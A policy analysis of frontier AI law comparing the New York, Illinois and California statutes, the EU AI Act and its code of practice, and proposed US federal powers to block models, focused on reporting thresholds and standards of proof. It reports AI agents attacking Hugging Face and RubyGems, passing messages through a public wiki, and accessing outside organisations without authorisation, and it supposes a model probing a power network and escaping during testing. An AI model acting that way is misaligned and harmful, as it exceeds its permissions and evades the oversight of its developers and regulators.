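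The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, a comparison of the state bills, describes this ban as "strict liability", meaning liability without fault. That label is misleading, since a court cannot decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering what the developer could have done about it. The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* argued that the ban gave the attorney general extraordinary discretion to decide which risks are unreasonable. The attorney general would have chosen which companies to sue, but would then have had to convince a judge. The stronger complaint is that a developer could not have known in advance what the judge would decide.

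The word "probable" in the definition of critical harm might have turned the ban's low threshold into a high one for the misuse that worries legislators most. Harm inflicted by another person counted against the developer only if that person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Those activities also had to be a substantial factor in the harm, and reasonable precautions had to be capable of preventing or reducing it. If a model gives terrorists a 1 percent chance of carrying out a massacre, the risk may well be unreasonable, but a massacre is not a probable consequence of releasing the model. A developer could therefore have argued that the ban did not apply.

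The reporting rule was easier to meet than California's. A safety incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, a critical failure of technical controls, and unauthorised use of a model. The incident had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". This requires evidence only that the risk has increased, which is much easier to find than evidence that a catastrophe is likely.

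In the invented incident, either a model attacked a power company by itself or a stranger took control of a server that runs a frontier model. The monitoring failed either way. Both possibilities point to an increased risk, so the developer would probably have had to report before working out which had happened. Its 72 hours to report would have started when it learned of the incident or of facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one had occurred.

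Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaced the bill's whole text, dropping the release ban and reducing the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk and its four kinds of critical safety incident, so evidence of an increased risk is no longer enough to make an event a safety incident unless it comes from deception by a model.

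New York, however, kept its 72-hour deadline for developers to report incidents. The period starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that establish a "reasonable belief" that one has. The second trigger prevents a developer from postponing its report by never reaching a formal conclusion.

A reasonable belief is one that the known facts would lead a sensible person to hold, whether or not the developer holds it. Courts describe probable cause in similar words, and surveyed judges put probable cause at 45 to 50 percent on average. By that comparison, the investigators' 40 percent on day 3 is slightly too low and their 70 percent on day 10 is clearly enough. But judges might accept less for a report than for an arrest, because a short report is a much smaller burden.

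New York also gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to issue rules and consider additional reporting requirements. The office could use this power to explain what a reasonable belief is, or to ask for reports on near misses. California's emergency office has no comparable general power under SB 53. A California state department can only recommend changes to certain definitions, which the legislature would have to adopt.

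### What Illinois added

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The final votes were 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the "foreseeable and material risk" definition, but its 72-hour deadline runs only from facts that establish a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. In New York, the deadline can also run from a "determination". Omitting that alternative makes little difference, because a company that has properly determined that an incident occurred will also have grounds for believing it.

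Illinois's main addition is an annual independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires one. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later. The auditor must see unredacted material and report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's transparency requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor must also describe any material deviations.

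An audit can show that a company ignored its own test for dangerous autonomy, but not that the test was too lenient. In the example, an auditor could check whether the company's response on day 3 matched its published promises, but would have no legal power to decide that 40 percent should have been enough. The company chooses and pays the auditor, though neither may have a financial interest in the other and the payment cannot depend on the findings.

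### When the report falls due

The table shows when the developer would have to report the invented incident, assuming a court accepts that an unprompted search for weaknesses in a power network demonstrates a material increase in catastrophic risk. A developer could dispute this, since the search did no damage.

| Text | What starts the clock | Likely starting point | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
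| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Learning of the incident, or a "reasonable belief" in it | Day 1 | Day 4 |
| Amended RAISE Act | "Determination" or "reasonable belief" | Day 10 | Day 13 |
| Illinois SB 315 | "Reasonable belief" | Day 10 | Day 13 |
| California SB 53 | "Discovering" the incident | Day 20 | Day 35 |

The committee's June 2024 version of SB 1047 would probably have required a report by day 4 too, because it also covered failures of technical controls that "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm. California's current law, SB 53, does not define "discovering", so its deadline could be earlier than day 35 if a court decided that the developer had discovered the incident on day 10. Under California's time limits for lawsuits, discovery can include having reason to suspect wrongdoing, but a court might not apply that meaning to a law with penalties.

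Of the 31 days between the first and last rows, 12 come from the difference in deadlines and 19 from the difference in how certain the developer must be before the deadline starts to run. If the investigation had stalled at 40 percent certainty, the developer would still have had to report under the 2025 New York text, but probably never under the three laws that replaced or followed it.

By the earlier calculation, a high threshold does not suit a duty as light as filing a short report. The best argument for it is that officials could otherwise receive so many reports of minor faults that they miss the serious ones. Lawyers might also advise companies to report everything, to be safe. A legislature could address this by letting developers submit doubtful cases in a brief monthly list, while keeping the 72-hour report for cases that meet the present test.

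### Enforcement and criticism

No penalty under SB 53 appears to have been made public by early December 2026. The best-known accusation is the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI broke its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex. Only California's attorney general can take such a claim to court under the penalty provision. New York's amended law and the Illinois law are not yet in force.

The lack of public cases is weak evidence of how well developers are complying. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and its first anonymised summary is due from January 2027. New York's is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Even then, a summary that listed no incidents could mean either that the models behaved well or that nobody could show they had behaved badly.

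Critics who favour lighter regulation object less to the final probability wording than to the number of laws. Levi and colleagues describe a growing patchwork of state rules, though Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three frontier laws similar enough to amount to a national standard. The laws let developers satisfy some duties by following an equivalent federal standard, if officials designate one, and some proposals in Congress would override state rules. The remaining differences are manageable for developers. For example, a company that reports every reasonable belief that an incident has occurred within 72 hours of forming it will also meet California's 15-day deadline.

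Critics who want stronger rules have lost more since 2024. None of the three laws lets a state block a model because it poses an unreasonable risk, and California dropped the audits that an earlier version of SB 53 required. The argument for accepting these weaker rules is that governments do not yet know enough to set good safety standards. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way to start with structured transparency and gather the evidence that later regulation will need.

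That is a good reason to postpone a release ban, which is expensive when it is wrong, but not to set a high reporting threshold. If the law is meant to gather evidence, ambiguous incidents are among the most useful to report, because officials can learn of a danger from them before anyone can prove it.

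## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

California, New York and Illinois cover developers according to computing power and revenue, so nobody has to prove that a model is dangerous before the duties apply. The EU's AI Act also starts with computing power, but it treats this as evidence of capability and lets the developer dispute the inference. It also gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, powers found in none of the three state laws, including the power to have a model taken off the market.

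### The computing-power presumption

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's online text of Article 51, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. *Recital 111*, a part of the preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

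Under Article 52, the provider (the company that puts the model on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of when the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". Suppose a company plans a 90-day training run of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at a steady pace. The model will cross the threshold on day 30, but the company knows this before training starts, so its notice is due within the first two weeks of training at the latest.

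With the notice, the provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics". The Commission decides whether the provider has demonstrated this. The Act gives no percentage, but the provider bears the burden of proof and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge reports in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) that the case must rest on the model's capabilities. A very capable model with excellent safeguards would therefore probably still be classified as presenting systemic risk. Article 51 classifies a model as soon as it meets the condition, so the duties seem to apply while the Commission considers the arguments.

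In *Kansas v. Glover*, the deputy could assume that the owner was driving the truck because owners usually drive their own vehicles. The EU's presumption likewise depends on heavily trained models usually being among the most capable, which is becoming less true. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years.

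If 200 models exceeded the threshold and only 20 matched the best, the presumption would be wrong nine times out of ten, and most providers would need a rebuttal that the Act describes as exceptional. The experts suggested raising the threshold, making rebuttals faster or considering measures other than computing power. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The threshold was still 10<sup>25</sup> in the text of 27 July 2026, after the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, had changed other parts of the Act.

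This over-enforcement is less serious than it would be under a release ban, because providers in the class must assess and reduce risks, protect their models and report serious incidents, but do not need permission to sell.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The criteria, in an annex that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, include test results, autonomy and reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A provider that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give "objective, detailed and new reasons".

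The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which creates a different gap. Suppose the best models of 2026 can help an amateur make a pathogen, and a model released in 2028 can do the same but is far behind the best models of its time. Its provider could argue that its capabilities no longer match the most advanced, even though it is just as useful to the amateur. Like Google, the provider could add that attackers already have equally capable models, but that is fair only if the older models are still available and have weak safeguards.

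### From suspicion to withdrawal

Under Article 91, the Commission may request any information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance", even if it does not suspect a breach.

Article 90 contains the first wording about certainty. A scientific panel of independent experts may send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. "Reason to suspect" resembles reasonable suspicion, the lowest American standard. Because the risk must be "concrete" and "identifiable", the panel must name a particular danger, but it does not have to show that the danger is probable.

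An alert needs support from at least a simple majority of the panel, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). This vote does not account for how strongly members hold their views. If 40 percent of them were almost certain of a danger and the rest saw no reason for suspicion, the panel could not issue an alert.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model and demand access to it, including its source code. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may act to judge compliance if the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, "in particular" after an alert. The article does not require any level of suspicion.

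Article 93 sets a higher standard for requesting safeguards. The Commission may do so if the AI Office's evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk to the EU. "Substantiated" means there must be evidence, but a concern is less than a finding, so the Commission probably does not have to think the danger is more likely than not.

The trial with 40 volunteers, in which nine succeeded with the model and five without it, would give the panel reason to suspect a danger. It would only weakly support a serious and substantiated concern, because chance could explain the gap. But the AI Office could repeat the trial with 400 volunteers, and the same success rates would then probably be enough to support such a concern.

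| Power | Wording on certainty | Effect on the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | None; the information must be "necessary" to assess compliance | Supplies documents |
| Issue an alert (Article 90) | "reason to suspect" | May face an investigation |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | None | Gives access to the model |
| Request safeguards (Article 93) | "serious and substantiated concern" | Reduces the risk |
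| Restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93) | None; the measure must be "necessary and appropriate" | Loses some or all sales in the EU |

The required certainty rises with the severity of the Commission's powers up to requests for safeguards, but the Act attaches no certainty wording to the most severe power, which covers restricting or recalling a model. On a literal reading, the Commission needs an evaluation before it can request a filter for dangerous biology questions, but not before it can recall the whole model. One argument for not requiring an evaluation first is that it could take months, and a temporary restriction might be urgent.

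A recall based on weak evidence would still be hard to defend in court. A recall is not "necessary" if safeguards would be enough, and the general EU principle of proportionality also requires comparing the two. As in the earlier calculation, that comparison raises the probability of danger needed to justify a block.

The Commission may often avoid the question of how certain it must be. The AI Office can begin a "structured dialogue" with a provider before requesting a measure. If the provider offers to add safeguards, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. A provider might well accept this even when the evidence is doubtful, to avoid the risk of a worse outcome.

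### Precaution in the EU courts

If a provider challenged a measure, EU judges would probably consider the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a possible danger before scientists have settled whether it is real. EU judges have developed this principle mainly in cases about health and the environment.

The leading case is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). Farmers added the antibiotic virginiamycin to feed to make animals grow faster. In 1998, the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, withdrew the drug's authorisation. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria in people, making related human medicines less effective. Nobody had proved that this happened, and the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health. Pfizer, the only manufacturer, sued.

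The EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban. It held that authorities need not wait until a risk has been "fully" demonstrated, but may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk based on conjecture. Authorities must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow. They may reject their experts' conclusions, as the Council did, but only for reasons of comparable scientific weight.

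This minimum concerns the evidence for a risk more than its probability. A 1-in-1,000 danger supported by experiments could meet it even if a 1-in-10 danger based only on a guess could not. The D.C. Circuit set a similar minimum when it required a "more-than-theoretical basis" for ordering tests on an industrial chemical. In *Pfizer*, incomplete evidence was enough to support a ban.

Governments sometimes fail to meet the minimum. Denmark used to refuse permission to sell foods with added vitamins or minerals unless its population needed the nutrients. In *Commission v Denmark* (2003), the Court of Justice ruled this practice unlawful because Denmark had not assessed the risk in detail in each case.

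The result of nine against five is more than a hypothesis, so it would probably meet the *Pfizer* minimum, although the Act's wording requires more before the Commission requests safeguards. A model still in training is a harder case, because the only evidence may be a trend among earlier models. A court could accept a steady trend as scientific data or dismiss a forecast based on it as conjecture. The Commission would have some advantage, since EU judges generally overturn complex scientific assessments only for manifest error.

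### Doubt in the code of practice

The Act defines systemic risk partly by "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, fundamental rights or society (quoted from the Future of Life Institute's copy). The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" sets no fixed probability, and neither does foreseeability in American negligence law. The Act does not specify how much risk may remain when a provider releases a model, but the 2025 code of practice offers a procedure for deciding this. Signing the code is voluntary, but providers that do not sign must show compliance with the Act in some other way.

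Signatories must examine four systemic risks for every model in the class, however remote they seem: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks.

A signatory then estimates the probability and severity of each risk. It may give figures or use words such as "unlikely", which the code does not define. Two companies could therefore use the same word in their reports to the AI Office and mean very different odds, as the American analysts did in 1951.

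For each of the four dangers, the signatory must define measurable tiers based mainly on capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. It may proceed only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable". A signatory that cannot decide whether they are acceptable therefore must not proceed. Doubt counts against release, much as it counted in favour of safeguards under Anthropic's 2025 policy. The rule covers development and use as well as sale. A signatory must also act if it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable.

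The determination must include a safety margin for errors in testing, later improvements in the model and safeguards that might fail. Suppose a company sets a dangerous tier at a score of 60 on some test. Past tests have understated what its models could do by up to 10 points, and better tools might add another 10 after release. To cover both, the company would have to treat any model that scores 40 or more as having reached the tier. But the code requires only an "appropriate" margin, so another company could choose 5 points and defend that.

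If a company cannot find qualified outside evaluators, it may do the testing itself, but it must account for the extra uncertainty. This is sensible because the lack of an outside test then weakens the case for release instead of being ignored.

Providers choose how much risk is acceptable, and they can later change that choice. A signatory must confirm its framework at least two weeks before a release, but it can update the framework if it records the reasons and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is therefore too optimistic when it argues that fixing the tiers in advance prevents providers from adjusting their tolerance when they want to release a model. The office would see a change made to suit a release, and would then have to decide whether to object.

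The code also reduces over-enforcement by easing some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. The model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and the company must have no reasonable grounds to believe the model is materially riskier. California's SB 1047 once let developers make a similar comparison to claim an exemption before training, whereas the EU code relies on test results.

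### Which incidents providers must report

The Act requires providers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. Its definition covers events that directly or indirectly lead to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. An alarming event that causes none of these harms may therefore fall outside the definition.

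The code is more specific about uncertain cases. A signatory must report if its model led to the harm, or if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model did. The deadline is two days for disrupted infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

In the invented incident used to compare the state laws, investigators on day 3 put the chance that the model had probed a power company's network at 40 percent. That probably counts as a reasonable likelihood. If the probing is a serious cybersecurity breach, the report would be due on day 8 under the code, compared with day 13 in New York and day 35 in California. But the code's deadline runs from when the company becomes "aware of the involvement" of its model, and a company could argue that a 40 percent suspicion is not yet awareness.

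The probing might instead be a "near miss", which the code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Companies do not have to report near misses separately, but a near miss can oblige a company to reconsider its case that the model's risks are acceptable and to send the AI Office an updated report.

The code's cybersecurity category also has a weak legal basis. The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches, and the code gives the Act's definitions priority over its own wording. A provider could therefore argue that breaking into a company's computers is not a serious incident unless it also causes one of the harms the Act lists. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report its models' July attack on Hugging Face, but that the Act may not cover future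 incidents.

Another gap concerns unreleased models, because the Act excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A legal analysis on the Chinese site Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函* (2026), argues that a model that escapes during internal testing might therefore be outside the rules. The code covers development, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the Act. However, the duty to notify the Commission can begin during training, which would make little sense if the Act applied only to released models.

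The EU could close both gaps by adding serious cybersecurity breaches to the Act's definition and stating that the definition covers models still in testing. A lower standard of proof would not close them, because a provider could be certain of what its model did and still have no duty to report it.

OpenAI's reports suggest that the reporting threshold is unclear in practice. The company filed an incident report after its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). But it filed no formal report about its agents' attack in May on RubyGems, a service that distributes software, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

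### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Digital Omnibus did not delay these powers, though it postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, to 2027 and 2028.

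The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. Cornelißen reports that more than 30 providers received requests, mostly companies that were not already in informal talks with the office. In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases.

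The office then sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, namely the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, disclosed the requests in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) notes in *AI must remain under human direction*.

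On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as questioning the two companies. The Commission can ask questions without any suspicion, so the Act's wording on certainty cannot explain why it did not ask them sooner. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post.

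If the companies' answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate their models without first showing that the models are dangerous. Staffing may limit these evaluations more than the law does. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. A year earlier, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had recommended 100 staff for the office's safety unit.

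## US federal power to block a model

The EU's AI Act explicitly lets the European Commission take a model off the market. No US statute gives federal officials that power, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department achieved much the same result with export controls. It imposed them on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic cut off all users.

Governments use export controls to keep sensitive goods and technology out of foreign hands. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign citizen in the United States can also count as an export. A company with a very large online customer base cannot quickly check everyone's nationality, so its only safe way to comply may be to block everyone.

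The department's export powers come mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which sets no probability threshold and does not require a danger to be imminent. The Act limits controls to what national security or foreign policy requires, but lets officials decide what that is. It also exempts their decisions from the general law that lets companies challenge arbitrary agency actions in court, although a company can still claim that the government violated the Constitution.

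There is a reasonable case for using such a power on models like these. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reports that another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. A foreign intelligence service could do great damage with a model like that, and export controls can take effect much faster than Congress can pass a law.

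The case against the order concerns how the government acted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) calls the action "terrible" and ad hoc, and argues that this first use of the power permanently damaged relations with allies and the reliability of American technology. Four months was too short a time to know whether the damage was permanent, but foreign companies that had built products on either model had good reason to look for another supplier. Mowshowitz still thinks the government should be able to block a dangerous model before the dispute is settled, under a formal procedure that lets the developer quickly challenge the decision in court.

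Several such procedures are now before Congress. They differ in how imminent the danger must be and whether the government has to convince a judge before it acts.

### What "imminent" means

Two of the main proposals would let the government block a model only if the risk is imminent. In everyday speech, "imminent" means about to happen, but US safety laws treat a danger as imminent if it could arrive before a slower remedy would take effect.

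Section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act covers a workplace danger that "could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm", either immediately or before ordinary enforcement can remove it. Suppose a builder digs a deep trench without supporting its walls, and ordinary enforcement would take six weeks. The danger is imminent if a collapse could reasonably be expected within those six weeks, even if the trench will probably last the afternoon.

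A workplace inspector cannot close a dangerous trench. The Secretary of Labor has to petition a federal court, which can issue a temporary order without first hearing from the employer, but that order lasts no more than five days. If the Secretary arbitrarily fails to seek an order, the Act lets a worker at risk of injury sue to make the Secretary seek one.

Section 7 of the Toxic Substances Control Act lets the EPA ask a court to seize or restrict an "imminently hazardous" chemical. A risk is imminent if the chemical is "likely" to cause serious or widespread injury before an ordinary rule can protect people. "Likely" suggests a higher probability than "could reasonably be expected", but the injury can be much further off. An EPA rule can take years, so an injury expected in two years could count as imminent.

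Mining law defines imminent danger almost exactly as the workplace law does but uses a different procedure. A federal inspector who finds such a danger in a mine must order the miners out at once, and the operator can contest the order afterwards. Congress has already used both designs now proposed for AI, one in which officials must first persuade a judge and one in which they act and then defend the decision.

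In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a dispute over the cost of cleaning up contaminated land, the Supreme Court read the waste law to require a threat that already existed, though its effects could come later. By that reasoning, a public model that can already help terrorists make a pathogen poses an imminent danger even if they would need a year to use it. The reasoning applies less clearly to a model that might gain the ability in its next round of training.

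### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The cosponsors included Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would cover a developer's training and internal use of a model as well as its release.

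The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm on the scale set by California's SB 53, which is also the source of most of the definition's wording. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk".

In this definition, "present or impending" describes the risk, not the harm, and a model can pose a risk today of an attack next year. Read literally, the definition covers every catastrophic risk that already exists, and "imminent" excludes only risks that might arise in the more distant future. A developer would argue that Congress is unlikely to have chosen such an urgent word to exclude so little. A judge would decide without deferring to the department's reading. The drafters could avoid the dispute by adapting the workplace definition, so that a risk is imminent if it could cause the harm before the bill's slower procedures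 could prevent it.

The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a "preliminary determination", before making a full finding. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer would then have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide.

A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, but the Secretary could replace it with a 90-day final order and renew that order repeatedly, making a new finding each time. Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review the provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. A developer might therefore wait 45 days before a judge could consider the evidence. Even then, the judge could overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. A court upheld the EPA's rule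 on leaded petrol under the same lenient test, despite mixed evidence.

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define this phrase, but federal purchasing rules use it as the standard for suspending a contractor suspected of misconduct, where it means enough information to support a "reasonable belief". The D.C. Circuit compared that standard to probable cause in *Horne Brothers v. Laird* (1972). If the same meaning applied here, the Secretary could win the hearing with slightly weaker evidence than an ordinary civil case requires. The department that issued the order would also hold the hearing, possibly before an officer the Secretary had chosen.

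Other parts of the procedure would limit over-enforcement. An order could apply only to certain users or uses, or only until the developer added a particular safeguard. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the imminent risk had gone, and answer a developer's request to lift it within 14 days. If the developer could remove the danger, the order would have to explain how. The Secretary could still block the model completely. This would spare the Secretary from having to rule out milder measures first, as the EPA had to with asbestos, but it would also allow a block on a model that needed only a better filter.

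Unless it provided otherwise, an order would also apply to later models that the developer trained largely on the blocked model's outputs. This would stop a company from evading a block by copying the model into a new one. The rule could also block a small, harmless model that had learned only spelling or arithmetic from the blocked one.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The July text uses a different test for routine oversight. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed evaluator. The evaluator would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering "the probability and magnitude" of both.

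This test sets no fixed probability threshold, so a small chance of an enormous disaster can count as much as a large chance of a lesser one. But it compares the model's total benefits with its total risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $20 billion and expected harm of $1 billion, and a $10 million filter would prevent most of that harm. On a literal reading, the model passes without the filter because its benefits far exceed the risk. Learned Hand's rule for negligence would require the filter, since it costs much less than the harm it prevents. The bill would be better if it required every safeguard that is worth its cost and then tested whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

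If an evaluator determined that a model failed this test in a way that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the model to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could also act without a referral, and the emergency power does not mention benefits. A model could therefore pass its evaluation because its benefits justified the risk, and still be open to an emergency order.

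The bill protects these evaluators with a much stricter standard of proof than it sets for the Secretary. Somebody injured in a catastrophe could win a lawsuit against an evaluator only by proving wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. Evaluators might refuse the work if an honest mistake could ruin them, but this protection also means a careless evaluator would have little to fear from victims and would mainly risk losing its licence.

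### Reports that could lead to an order

The Secretary cannot act on a danger that nobody has reported. The July text would require a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts that establish a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. New York and Illinois use the same standard, but the July text would count more events as incidents, including unauthorised access to a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, and any loss of control of a model.

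In the hypothetical incident used to compare the state laws, either a model or an intruder with a stolen password attacked a power company's network. If the intruder would have had access to the model's weights, both explanations might involve a reportable event, and the developer would then have to report by day 4 without first finding out which is correct. If the weights were on another server, the deadline would probably be day 13, as in New York.

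A developer that failed to report could face a penalty of $1 million a day. Violating an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. With penalties like these, few companies would ignore an order while contesting it.

### The exclusivity clause

The July text is also meant to prevent another order like the one in June. It would make the emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over an order that bypassed the procedure.

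This clause has a gap because it depends on the reason officials give. They would have to follow the procedure if they claimed that a model would cause 1,000 deaths next week, but the clause would probably not apply if they claimed only that it might help a foreign army within five years. The weaker claim would give them more freedom, because they could use export controls instead. Congress could close the gap by covering any order that in practice withdraws a model from American users, whatever the stated reason.

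Trahan has since released a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, though the two are still talking, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The revised bill keeps the independent evaluators and a government power to block dangerous models. The July text would have overridden most state rules on the frontier risks it covered, but the revised bill would not override stronger state laws. A state could therefore set a lower threshold if the federal one turns out to be too high.

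### Anthropic's draft bill

In the policy framework it has promoted since June, Anthropic called for a government power to block models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", with safeguards to prevent officials from misusing that power. But the draft bill it gave to members of Congress, which Politico published in October, uses narrower wording.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A risk can be significant without being imminent, so the framework would cover some dangers that the draft leaves out.

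The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for the order rather than issue it itself, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The department would need to present its own detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.

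Suppose government scientists think a model can help amateurs make a pathogen, and the developer's scientists disagree. Both sides have reasonable evidence, but the judge finds the developer slightly more convincing. The developer would win under Anthropic's draft, but the government would probably win under the July FRONTIER Act, because a reasonable official could have reached its conclusion. The difference comes from the judge's role, since both texts use the word "imminent".

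The judge would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm that could result from leaving the model unblocked. A judge who had just found an imminent risk of mass death would still take that risk into account, but in a close case the one-sided list could tip the decision towards the developer.

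Hashim argues that the draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. It would set a high bar for the Commerce Department and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin reached a similar conclusion about court orders. A state that wants to stop a model could be worse off with a weak federal power in place of its own than with no federal law.

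### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes. Cimino wrote that a power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should apply "a meaningful standard" to guard against abuse. Cimino also accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used" and said Anthropic was open to changing the draft.

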